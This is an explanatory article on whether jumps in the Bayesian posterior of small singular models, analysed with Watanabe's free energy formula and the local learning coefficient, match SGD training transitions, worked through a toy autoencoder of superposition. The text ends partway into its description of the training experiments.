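# Do jumps in the Bayesian posterior of small models predict how large neural networks train?

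## Two kinds of sudden change, and three ways they could match

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. An algorithm starts the weights at random values and changes them a little at a time until the network does its task well. Often the errors barely fall for thousands of steps, then drop within a short stretch, and afterwards the network solves the problem in a different way. Sudden changes also occur in Bayesian statistics, an older account of learning from data that assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. In some models, a modest increase in data moves most of that probability from one kind of solution to another.

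For a few small models, researchers can work out where the Bayesian posterior should change suddenly and then check it, but for large networks they can only observe training. It would be useful if the changes in small models could predict how large networks train. No general theorem shows that they can, and "predict" could mean at least three different things here.

### Lowering a loss and updating a belief

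Training uses a score called the loss, which measures how badly a network does on some data. For many networks, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. A language model that gives the right next word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that word, and one that gives it a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6.

Picture the loss as a landscape in which each location is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss there. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a procedure for moving downhill in this landscape. Each step takes a random batch of examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, and shifts the weights a small distance that way. At any moment there is only one setting of the weights, and past data affect later steps only through their effect on that setting.

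Bayesian updating treats every setting as a hypothesis and assigns it a probability. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before any data arrive, and the likelihood is the probability of the data under a given hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescales the products to add up to one, which gives the posterior.

A drawer holds ninety-nine fair coins and one bent coin that lands heads with probability 0.75. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it repeatedly. The prior probability that the coin is bent is 1%. Each head multiplies the odds that it is bent by 1.5 (0.75/0.5), and each tail halves them. If three quarters of the tosses land heads, the posterior probability that the coin is bent is 12% after 20 tosses, 53% after 36 and 96% after 60. The posterior stays near 0 for a while and then moves close to 1, even though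 the evidence accumulates at a steady rate.

For a network, each setting of the weights $w$ is a hypothesis. The prior is usually a bell curve around zero for each weight, much like the random values from which training starts. Since the loss is an average of negative logarithms, the likelihood of $n$ independent examples is $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $L_n(w)$ is the average loss on them. The posterior is then

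$$p(w \mid D_n) \propto e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w),$$

where $D_n$ is the dataset and $\varphi$ the prior. So the same loss governs both procedures. SGD moves down it, and the posterior is densest where it is low, more sharply so as $n$ grows. The posterior probability of a whole region of weight space is the sum of this density over the region. A broad region of passable solutions can therefore outweigh a narrow region of better ones, as long as $n$ is small.

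### Jumps in examples and jumps in steps

In simple statistical models, such as a straight line fitted to points, more data only narrows the posterior around one best answer. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith et al., 2025) contrasts this smooth process with the one that Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes. The theory covers models, including neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights compute the same function. In these models, the posterior can concentrate in one region and then, near some dataset size, jump to another. Each region has a free energy, a number that combines how well it fits the data with how broad it is, and the jump happens where the two regions' free energies cross.

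The control variable for a posterior jump is the number of examples $n$. A jump between 900 and 1,100 examples, for example, is the difference between the posterior distributions at those two values of $n$, and nothing moves through weight space.

In a training transition, the control variable is the number of steps $t$, and the weights actually move as it increases. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, define these transitions using critical points, where the loss has zero slope in every direction. Near a critical point, the training steps become tiny and the loss curve flattens. A transition occurs when the weights move from near one critical point to near another without coming near any others in between.

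*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) gives a clean example. The network received 100 inputs, each plus or minus one, and had to learn a sum of four products that involved 1, 5, 9 and 14 of those inputs. The error fell in sudden drops separated by plateaus as the network learned one product after another. The length of each plateau depended on how many new inputs the network had to find at once. With $d$ inputs in all, the first product took on the order of $d$ training steps, the next two about $d^3$ each and the last about $d^4$.

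$n$ and $t$ are different quantities, though both can seem to measure how much the network has learned from. Someone who rereads the record of the same 20 coin tosses should still give the bent coin 12%, but a second pass of SGD over the same examples moves the weights again. In one set of runs, Chen and colleagues trained a small network on 1,000 examples, in batches of 20, for 4,500 passes, or 225,000 steps. $n$ stayed at 1,000 throughout, so the posterior for the dataset did not change, whatever transitions the network went through.

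The number of examples $n$ and the number of steps $t$ become proportional when training uses each example only once. With batches of $B$ examples, $n = Bt$, so a plot against steps is also a plot against data. Abbe and colleagues drew one fresh example per step, so $n$ and $t$ were equal. Early large language models came close to this case. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), developers mostly trained them for a single pass over the text. That is changing as fresh text runs short. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that training on a token (a word or piece of a word) a second time lowered the loss on new text by 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as training on a fresh one. The average value of repeats fell to half only after some four to ten passes, depending on the training budget. An exact posterior uses all the information in an example the first time,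 so repeats add nothing to it, whereas SGD evidently leaves a good deal of that information unused on the first pass.

For the same reason, quantities that are proportional are not necessarily interchangeable. Halving SGD's step size will usually delay a transition but has no effect on the posterior. Even the number of examples SGD needs depends on how it uses them. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a target whose largest hurdle is four new inputs, which takes about $d^3$ fresh examples, would take only about $d^2$ if SGD could reuse examples.

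### What "carry over" can mean

The data-size claim is that if one trains many networks to the end, each on a different amount of data, the finished networks change in kind at the dataset size where the posterior jumps. If this is true of large networks, a developer could use it to work out how much data a given ability needs. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested a claim of this type in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, using a network with a single attention layer, the component that lets a language model look back at earlier words. They separate which pattern the posterior makes most probable from "whether an optimizer reaches it".

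The training-time claim is that the changes a network goes through during a single run, as $t$ increases, match posterior jumps between the same regions as $n$ increases. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on AI alignment, states this hypothesis explicitly, proposing that SGD's preference at step $t$ evolves like that of the posterior "for some n increasing with t". The word "some" makes the claim easier to satisfy, because without a rule for converting steps into examples, the hypothesis specifies the order of the stages but not their timing. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of Chen and colleagues' paper, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD training has no rigorous justification so far.

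Chen and colleagues propose a narrower version, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that a posterior jump between the same two regions underlies each training transition. The hypothesis allows for posterior jumps with no counterpart in training, for instance because a barrier of high loss separates the two regions. In their toy autoencoder, they found a posterior jump that they never saw SGD make.

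Finally, the distribution claim is that if we train a network many times from different random starts, the solutions will turn up in proportion to their posterior probability. The posterior would then give the odds that the next run ends in a particular kind of solution. There are theoretical reasons to expect a looser match. *You Are What You Eat* notes that the weights SGD finds are not necessarily the most probable ones, and *Almost Bayesian* (2025) derives a long-run distribution for SGD that equals the posterior only after a correction for how easily SGD can get into each region.

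Some of these claims can be true while others are false, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all of them. For example, suppose a task has a crude solution and an exact one, and the posterior jumps from the region around the crude solution to the region around the exact one at 1,000 examples.

An engineer might find that trained networks learn a crude solution from fewer than 1,000 examples and the exact solution from more, as the data-size claim requires. The training-time claim would still be false if the runs on 5,000 examples went from random weights to the exact solution without coming near the crude one. The distribution claim would also be false if those runs all ended in one small part of the exact region that holds 1% of the posterior.

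Alternatively, every run might pass through the crude solution and then move on to the exact one. The training-time claim would then hold. But a long enough run on 500 examples would also reach the exact solution, even though the posterior for 500 examples is concentrated in the crude region. We would expect this because each training step is meant to lower the loss. Finished networks would then show no change at 1,000 examples, and their endpoints would not resemble posterior samples.

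If the distribution claim held at every dataset size, the data-size claim would follow, because endpoints that match the posterior on both sides of 1,000 examples must mostly change kind there. Testing the distribution claim at a single size doesn't establish the data-size claim. Endpoints could match the posterior at 5,000 examples while runs on 2,000 get stuck in the crude region, so that finished networks change kind at 3,000 rather than 1,000. The runs on 5,000 might also reach the exact region through a third solution that never has much posterior probability.

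Experiments show partial agreement of this sort. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on regression problems drawn from a fixed set of tasks. With a moderate number of tasks, the networks first approached a general method and later moved towards one specialised to the training tasks, the order in which the posterior should move as $n$ grows. With many tasks, the networks never left the general method, although in theory the posterior eventually should. Carroll and colleagues could not determine whether the networks lacked capacity, had trained too briefly, or were showing a real difference between SGD and Bayesian inference.

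### Why people care

Most of the interest comes from developmental interpretability, a research programme that Jesse Hoogland and colleagues proposed in 2023. Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside a trained network. Those in the developmental branch hope to do this by studying the network's transitions during training one at a time, because they think a single change is easier to understand than the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one of the programme's aims as finding out whether phase transitions can characterise how capabilities develop during training. Sudden changes also matter for safety because, as Lavie and colleagues point out, a model that gains a capability abruptly could move into a higher risk class before anyone has prepared for it.

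The programme takes its definition of a transition from the Bayesian theory, which has a precise one. Lee and colleagues describe the method, which is to model the path of SGD as an idealised Bayesian learning process, use singular learning theory to predict stages, and then look for those stages in real networks. Recent work continues in this way, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the surroundings of each point on the training path as a small Bayesian model. The link to SGD training is still a conjecture. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models but only "conjecturally related" to stages in SGD training. If the training-time claim is false for large networks, the programme's measurements could still be useful, but there would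 be little reason to call what they detect a Bayesian phase transition.

The main obstacle is that an exact posterior covers every possible setting of the weights. Murfet told AXRP that probably nobody will ever have a technique for accurately modelling the posterior of a very large network. Researchers can observe such a network's training transitions, but they have no list of its posterior jumps to compare them with.

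## Why a Bayesian posterior jumps

Consider a network with only two weights, which multiplies its input $x$ first by $a$ and then by $b$. If the data follow $y = 6x$, the weights 2 and 3 fit perfectly, but so do 1 and 6, or 12 and 0.5. The best settings form a curve, and we can't distinguish between them with any amount of data. If the data follow $y = 0$, the fit is perfect whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form two lines that cross where both are zero.

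There are many more ways to change a larger network's weights without changing its function. For example, two hidden units can swap places, and a unit whose output is multiplied by zero can have any input weights. Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and every small change in the weights alters the predictions to first order. All other models, including neural networks, are singular.

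In a regular model, the loss around the best setting is shaped like a bowl. The posterior over a bowl is a bell curve whose width shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the standard formula for its volume divides by the square root of the product of the bowl's curvatures. In a singular model, some of those curvatures are zero, so the formula divides by zero. Sometimes leaving out the flat directions solves the problem. At any point on the curve $ab = 6$, for example, one direction is flat and the other is an ordinary bowl. Where two lines cross, the directions can't be separated this way, and a bell curve is the wrong shape for the posterior no matter how much data there is.

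### The volume of nearby solutions

The local learning coefficient (LLC) replaces curvature with a measure of how many nearby settings do almost as well. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the settings near a solution $w^*$ that have a loss within $\epsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. The LLC measures how fast $V(\epsilon)$ shrinks as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

If a model has a single weight $w$ and its loss is $w^2$, the weights with loss at most $\epsilon$ form an interval of length $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Cutting $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 shortens the interval from 0.2 to 0.02. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, and the same cut only shortens it from 0.63 to 0.2. The LLC is the exponent of $\epsilon$, so it is 1/2 for $w^2$ and 1/4 for $w^4$, whose minimum is more degenerate.

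In general, for small $\epsilon$,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity, usually 1. Two weights are enough to show how these numbers vary:

| Loss near the solution | Settings with the lowest loss | LLC ($\lambda$) | Multiplicity ($m$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | a point | 1 | 1 |
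| $w_1^2$ | a line | 1/2 | 1 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^2$ | two crossing lines | 1/2 | 2 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^4$ | two crossing lines, one with flatter surroundings | 1/4 | 1 |

The two-weight network belongs in the second row when the data follow $y = 6x$ and in the third when they follow $y = 0$, so how degenerate a network is depends on the data. For more complicated losses, the theory relies on a 1964 theorem by Heisuke Hironaka, which guarantees a change of coordinates that turns the loss into a product of powers, like those in the last two rows. One can then compute the LLC from the exponents.

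A regular model with $d$ weights has an LLC of $d/2$, so doubling the LLC gives a rough effective number of weights. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) also interpret the LLC as a number of bits. If the LLC is $\lambda$, halving an already small error takes about $\lambda$ more bits to specify the weights.

The LLC measures complexity for a particular model, so a solution with a low LLC need not be simple in the everyday sense. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one weight $w$ between 0 and 1 that computes $w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The lookup table has an LLC of 1/16 and the identity function has an LLC of 1/2, because the eighth power makes the model very insensitive to $w$ near zero, where it computes the lookup table.

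### Two regions compete

Suppose a region $W$ surrounds one kind of solution and has its lowest loss at $w^*$. The region's free energy is minus the logarithm of its total posterior weight before normalisation:

$$F_n(W) = -\log \int_W e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

If one region's free energy is lower than another's by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, it has ten times the posterior probability. Watanabe proved that, under certain conditions, as $n$ grows

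$$F_n(W) = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

Here $L_n(w^*)$ is the average loss on the $n$ examples at the region's best setting, and $\lambda$ and $m$ are the LLC and multiplicity at that setting. $O_p(1)$ is a random term that depends on the dataset and stays bounded as $n$ grows.

The volume law gives a rough derivation. A setting whose loss is $\epsilon$ above the minimum has $e^{-n\epsilon}$ times the posterior weight of the best setting, so only settings with loss within about $1/n$ of the minimum keep much of their weight. These settings occupy a volume of $V(1/n)$, or about $c\,n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$, and each has a weight of about $e^{-nL_n(w^*)}$. Multiplying the volume by the weight and taking minus the logarithm gives the formula.

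The loss term grows in proportion to $n$, while the LLC term grows only in proportion to $\log n$. A degenerate region with a higher loss can therefore have most of the posterior probability only while $n$ is small.

Suppose region A has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 2, and region B has a loss of 0.08 and an LLC of 5. Ignoring the multiplicity and the bounded terms, their free energies are $0.10n + 2\log n$ and $0.08n + 5\log n$.

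| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 62.4 | 71.1 | 5,700 to 1 for A |
| 900 | 103.6 | 106.0 | 11 to 1 for A |
| 1,042 | 118.1 | 118.1 | even |
| 1,200 | 134.2 | 131.5 | 15 to 1 for B |
| 2,000 | 215.2 | 198.0 | 29 million to 1 for B |

The odds are even at the critical sample size, about 1,042 examples. They are ten to one against B at about 910 examples and ten to one for B at about 1,180. Near the tie, each new example raises the odds for B by only about 1.7%, but these small factors multiply, as with the bent coin. If both the loss gap and the LLC gap were a hundred times larger, the tie would stay at 1,042 and the same change in odds would take about three examples.

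These figures use long-run average losses, and the gap in a particular dataset will be somewhat different. If the difference in loss between A and B has a standard deviation of 0.1 from one example to the next, the tie will typically come around 190 examples earlier or later. A plot averaged over many datasets will therefore show a more gradual change than a plot of any one of them.

If we ignore the smaller terms, A and B tie when $n/\log n$ equals the increase in LLC divided by the decrease in loss, here 3/0.02 = 150. If B had both a lower loss and a lower LLC, the formula would predict no jump, because A would never be ahead. Jumps therefore usually go towards lower loss and higher LLC.

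The same ratio determines the order of several jumps. Suppose we add a region C with a loss of 0.075 and an LLC of 8. C's LLC is 3 higher than B's, but its loss is only 0.005 lower, so the ratio is 600 and the second jump comes at about 5,100 examples. If C had a loss of 0.05 instead, the posterior would jump straight from A to C at about 800 examples, and B would never hold most of the posterior probability. A training run could still pass through B, and the training-time claim would then need a weaker match, in which B becomes more probable than A but is never the most probable region.

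### What the formula leaves open

The formula describes the limit as $n$ goes to infinity, but a jump happens at a particular finite $n$. Chen and colleagues call this "a fundamental tension" and note that theory alone may not resolve it for a given model. At a few hundred or a few thousand examples, the terms the two-region calculation left out are not negligible. For example, if B had a multiplicity of 2, the two regions would tie at about 930 examples instead of 1,042.

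The prior contributes to the bounded term, because a region's posterior weight depends on its prior probability. If the prior gave B a tenth as much weight as the simple calculation assumes, the tie would move to about 1,180. For one jump in their toy autoencoder, Chen and colleagues calculated a critical sample size of 327 without the prior's contribution and 380 with it. They treat the prior as the main source of the constants but acknowledge that these terms are not well understood. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, also caution that lower-order terms may affect which region has the most posterior weight.

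The proof also requires the log-likelihood to be analytic, meaning that a power series reproduces it exactly near every setting of the weights. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a kink that no power series can reproduce. The introductory post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* says this seems unimportant, but a reader disputed that. Switching to a smooth function would avoid the kink, but the reader expected this to make the LLC harder to compute. In Chen and colleagues' autoencoder, which uses ReLU, the loss is analytic at many, but not all, of the relevant solutions.

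Another condition, relatively finite variance, requires among other things that all the best settings make the same predictions. It holds whenever some setting of the network reproduces the true process exactly, as in experiments where another network of the same kind generated the data. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. They add that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the formula may still hold for a network that violates them.

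### Estimating the LLC

Exact LLCs are known for only a few kinds of model. For other networks, researchers estimate the LLC at a setting $w^*$ by sampling weights nearby and recording how much the loss rises:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big).$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over weights drawn with probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2}$. This distribution changes the posterior by scaling the influence of the data by $\beta$, the inverse temperature, and adding a pull of strength $\gamma$ that keeps the samples near $w^*$.

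This works because of the volume law. If $V(\epsilon)$ is proportional to $\epsilon^\lambda$ and the pull is weak, the density of samples whose loss is $\epsilon$ above the minimum is proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta\epsilon}$. The mean of that distribution is $\lambda/(n\beta)$, so multiplying the average rise in loss by $n\beta$ recovers $\lambda$.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) traces the method to a 2013 theorem by Watanabe, which implies that the estimate is unbiased for large $n$ if $\beta = 1/\log n$. Watanabe's version measured the whole weight space, so the sampler had to find the global minima first, which is very hard in a large model. The local version starts at a solution $w^*$ found by training. Each step of its Langevin sampler combines the gradient on a random batch, the pull towards $w^*$, and random noise. *Compressibility Measures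 Complexity* (2025) uses a variant for transformers that adapts the step size to each weight.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another, much as the two-weight network does with single numbers. The estimates agreed closely with the exact learning coefficients Miki Aoyagi had derived for these networks. This held for networks of up to 100 million weights, whether sampling started from a true solution or one that SGD had found. This is good evidence that sampling can work at scale. But these are unusually convenient networks, with synthetic data that they could fit exactly, and Lau and colleagues had to tune the sampler separately for each size range.

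Elsewhere the estimate depends on several assumptions:

- **The sampler has to explore the right area.** Steps that are too small or runs that are too short give an underestimate, and steps that are too large give an overestimate. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) warns that if $n\beta$ is too small, the samples can cross into another basin. A strong pull prevents this but can drown out the loss.
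- **The starting point should be a local minimum.** If the sampler finds lower losses nearby, the estimate can come out negative, which an LLC can never be. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) points out that ordinary training does not guarantee an exact minimum.
- **The pull towards $w^*$ must not change the answer.** Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimator converges to the LLC for suitable values of $\gamma$, but they have not proved it.

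When the true LLC is unknown, Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates from similar models under the same sampler settings, rather than trusting the absolute values. These comparisons are enough to track changes during training. Predicting a critical sample size is harder because it requires the actual difference in LLC between two regions. In the invented example, raising B's LLC from 5 to 6 would move the tie from a sample size of 1,042 to about 1,460.

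### Vaintrob's objection

Dmitry Vaintrob, who has co-written research on the LLC estimator, questions whether singularities explain what it measures. In the essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT is singular learning theory), he accepts that Watanabe's formula is correct for a fixed network as $n$ goes to infinity, but doubts that real networks are anywhere near that limit. For a network with very many weights, the formula's error at a realistic $n$ could be enormous, and in the worst case the data needed to reduce it grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights. He concedes that such worst cases often don't arise in practice.

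He also argues that exact singularities are fragile. Suppose the loss is $w^4 + 0.01w^2$ rather than $w^4$. Very close to zero the second term dominates, so the true LLC is 1/2. But at losses well above 0.0001 the first term dominates, and the volume shrinks as if the LLC were about 1/4. Since $n$ examples are enough to distinguish losses about $1/n$ apart, the posterior behaves roughly like the singular case at 100 examples and like the regular case at a million. Any small mismatch between the network and its task can have this effect, so the theorem's limit may be a poor guide to the posterior over the range of $n$ that matters.

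The first of Vaintrob's two examples is a network that learns modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. An analysis that treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from a shared distribution predicts the network's Bayesian behaviour, and experiments agree. In this analysis, the main part of the free energy comes from the large number of neurons rather than from any singularity. Its coefficient is an integral over the shared distribution, whereas an LLC must be a rational number.

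The second example approximates a large weight matrix by the product of two thinner ones. Watanabe's formula makes a useful prediction here if some of the matrix's components have a strength of exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. But in trained networks, the strengths decrease gradually from one component to the next. Vaintrob reports that treating the weak components as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, although the essay omits most of the calculation.

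The closest thing to a technical reply is a separate paper, *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025). A commenter on the post *Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it* recommended it when asking Vaintrob for more detail. Chen and Murfet break the patterns in text into components called modes, which range from common word pairs to very rare ones. They prove that, under certain conditions, the weakest modes hardly affect an LLC estimate. The estimate then describes a simplified version of the data, and raising $\beta$ brings rarer patterns into the measurement.

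This would explain why the estimator gives stable results for language models, whose weights are unlikely to be at a true minimum. A network may be close to a minimum for the patterns it has learned so far, even if it is not at one for the full data. But the theorem's conditions are demanding. The curvature of the loss must stay below 30 at the settings Chen and Murfet used for Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion weights. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but they cite a value of 150 for a much smaller image network.

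In their reply, they also accept much of the objection, since they treat the estimate as a property of the data at a chosen resolution rather than as the LLC in Watanabe's limit. For Pythia they set $n\beta$ to 10, which would correspond to a dataset of about 36 examples under Watanabe's choice of $\beta$. The paper does not work through Vaintrob's two examples.

Posterior jumps can still occur if Vaintrob's objection is right. Every region has a free energy at every $n$, whether or not Watanabe's formula approximates it well, and the posterior shifts wherever two free energies cross. But we could no longer predict the crossing from just two numbers per region. We would have to calculate or sample the free energies directly, which is feasible only for small models.

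### Jumps without new data

Changing the prior or the process that generates the data can also make free energies cross, and Chen and colleagues mention jumps of this kind. Suppose the prior on each weight is a bell curve of width $\sigma$, which adds $\|w^*\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$ to a region's free energy. Suppose also that B's solution has larger weights than A's, so that its $\|w^*\|^2$ is greater by 20. At 1,400 examples, a width of 1 makes A about forty times as probable as B. Widening the prior to 2, with the same data, makes B about forty times as probable as A.

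Changing the temperature can also make the posterior jump. In *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, Plummer (2026) raises the likelihood to a power $\beta$, the inverse temperature, before multiplying it by the prior. At $\beta = 0$ only the prior remains, and at $\beta = 1$ the result is the ordinary posterior. Since the data enter through $n\beta L_n(w)$, raising $\beta$ is roughly like adding examples. With 5,000 examples, the invented regions A and B would tie at about $\beta = 0.21$.

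Plummer sampled these distributions for three singular models: a mixture of two bell curves, a regression whose coefficient matrix has limited rank, and a network with ten hidden units. For each, he tracked a measure of the model's structure, such as the effective number of active units, and how much it fluctuated between samples. As $\beta$ rose, the average changed smoothly, while the fluctuations peaked partway through the change. In the network, redundant units dropped out. Near $\beta = 0$, these units are active because the prior gives them random weights rather than because a good solution needs them, so their disappearance doesn't conflict with the rule that jumps lead to higher LLCs.

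A jump between two regions should produce a peak like this. For example, a quantity that equals 2 in region A and 5 in region B has a variance of 2.25 when the regions are equally probable, but only 0.74 when one is ten times as probable as the other. Plummer also derives an identity showing that a quantity's average can change quickly with $\beta$ only if the quantity has a large enough covariance with the log-likelihood.

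However, a gradual change within one region can also produce a peak, and Plummer calls the experiments illustrative. The mixture model gives identical predictions for the means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, so with a symmetric prior the exact posterior is equally divided between them at every temperature. Plummer describes the posterior settling on one of the two as $\beta$ rises, but with such a prior only the sampler can do that, by getting stuck on one side.

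## A toy autoencoder, both sampled and trained

To test whether training transitions match posterior jumps, we need a network that SGD can train, a posterior that a computer can sample, and a list of regions to look for. Chen and colleagues had all three for an autoencoder with 18 weights. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. Researchers at Anthropic introduced this one in 2022 as a toy model of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

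### Six features in two dimensions

Each input is a list of six numbers, one per feature. In every example, one randomly chosen feature has a strength $\mu$ between 0 and 1 and the other five are zero. The network computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b),$$

where $W$ has two rows and six columns, and $b$ holds six further weights called biases. The loss is the squared error, summed over the six outputs and averaged over examples.

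We can picture the columns of $W$ as six arrows in a plane. When feature $i$ has strength $\mu$, output $j$ is $\mu\,W_i\cdot W_j + b_j$, or zero if that number is negative. The dot product $W_i\cdot W_j$ is positive only if the arrows are less than 90 degrees apart. It is zero if they are at right angles, so features with perpendicular arrows don't interfere with each other.

Four arrows of length 1 at right angles therefore reproduce four features perfectly. If the network ignores the other two features, its loss is 0.111. With five features, the arrows form a pentagon, and neighbours are only 72 degrees apart. The best pentagon limits the interference with biases of −0.28 and compensates with longer arrows, of length 1.17. A feature of strength 1 then comes out as 1.09, and each of its two neighbours as 0.14 instead of zero. The hexagon represents all six features, but less accurately.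 Its biases are −0.62, so it outputs zero for any feature weaker than about 0.35.

Chen and colleagues proved that these polygons are critical points of the loss. They catalogued 18 families of critical points for the six-feature network, without claiming that the list is complete. For three of them, they derived exact LLCs:

| Solution | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Pentagon with one positive bias | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
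| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

At these three solutions, the LLC is half the number of directions in which the loss rises. Rotating the whole hexagon doesn't change the loss, so the loss rises in 17 of the 18 directions and the LLC is 8.5. The pentagon has three more free directions, because the sixth feature's arrow (two numbers) and its negative bias (one number) can vary without affecting any output. In the middle row of the table, the sixth bias is 1/12, the average value of that feature, and the network always outputs this constant as its guess for that feature. The bias and the arrow both affect the loss there, so the three free directions disappear.

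The pentagon has a higher loss and a lower LLC than the hexagon, so the free energy formula predicts that the posterior will jump from the pentagon to the hexagon as $n$ grows.

### Sampling the posterior

To look for the jump, Chen and colleagues used the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which uses the gradient to make long moves through weight space and ends each move when it starts to double back. The prior on each weight was a bell curve of width 1. At each value of $n$, they generated ten datasets and ran six chains on each from random starting points, which gave 3,000 samples per dataset. They grouped the samples by the number of corners in the arrows' outline and the number of positive biases.

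The formula predicted a jump at about 600 examples. In the samples, the most common solution changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700.

Sorting samples by their number of corners could be misleading if many had five corners but weren't close to the ideal pentagon. To check for this, the researchers grouped similar samples with a clustering method and inspected several from each group. Above 400 examples, the samples were close to known critical points. Below 400, the posterior was more spread out and other solutions began to appear, so they advise against giving much weight to the agreement in that range.

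They repeated the experiment with fewer features. With five features, the posterior moved from the square to the pentagon, as the formula predicted. The formula also correctly predicted that a square with one positive bias would never be the most probable solution, even though its loss is lower than the plain square's. With four features, the square has zero loss, so it should be the most probable solution at every $n$, and they found that it was.

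The sampler failed at larger $n$. At 4,000 examples, most chains began near the pentagon with a positive bias and rarely left, because the posterior was so concentrated around each solution. The proportion of hexagons depended mainly on how many chains had started near one. If sampling breaks down this early in a network with 18 weights, direct checks like this won't extend to large networks.

### Where the prediction of 601 comes from

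From the pentagon to the hexagon, the loss falls by 0.02055 and the LLC rises by 1.5. Chen and colleagues also include the prior's preference for small weights, which adds 2.75 to the hexagon's free energy relative to the pentagon's. To find the tie, they solve

$$-0.02055\,n + 1.5\log n + 2.75 = 0$$

and get $n = 601$. Without the prior's contribution, the answer would be 445.

There is also a discrepancy of a factor of two. The paper defines the likelihood as proportional to $e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|x-f(x)\|^2}$, so each example should add half its squared error to the free energy. The losses in the table are full squared errors, and the calculation uses them without halving them. The predicted tie depends heavily on both choices:

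| | Without the prior's contribution | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Full squared error | 445 | 601 |
| Half the squared error | 1,010 | 1,317 |

According to the appendix on sampling, the sampler used the likelihood with the factor of one half. If so, the corresponding prediction is 1,317, about twice the observed value. Chen and colleagues don't discuss the mismatch. Perhaps the sampling code also left out the factor, in which case the published calculation applies to what they sampled.

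Alternatively, the constants that the calculation neglects may make up the difference, though they would have to favour the hexagon by a factor of between 200 and 500. That is possible, because the prior's contribution is only part of the constant term. The usual formula for the volume of a bowl has a factor of $\sqrt{2\pi}$ for each direction in which the loss rises, and the hexagon has three more such directions than the pentagon. The three extra factors multiply to 15.7, which almost exactly cancels the prior's contribution. The curvatures of the two bowls and the volume of the pentagon's free directions would also change the result. The published constant for the pentagon is only a lower bound, because it leaves out the size of the sixth bias.

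The close match between 601 and the observed range is therefore weaker evidence for the formula than it appears. The direction of the jump is better supported, because it follows from the hexagon's lower loss and higher LLC, and it also appeared in the sampling, independently of the calculation.

For larger networks, we would have to estimate the LLCs as well. Here the estimates were 7.7 for the pentagon and 9.0 for the hexagon, and using them would move the prediction from 601 to about 540. So in this network, errors in the LLC estimates affect the prediction less than how we treat the constants.

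### Training the same network

For their first training runs, Chen and colleagues used the 1,000 examples, batches of 20 and 4,500 passes described earlier. Each run started from a square with a little random noise added. They chose this start so that runs would soon pass near high-loss critical points, which makes transitions easier to see. Even so, only about a quarter of the 30 random seeds produced a transition.

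In the second set, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at $n = 100$ and trained each for 5,000 passes over a dataset of 1,000 examples.

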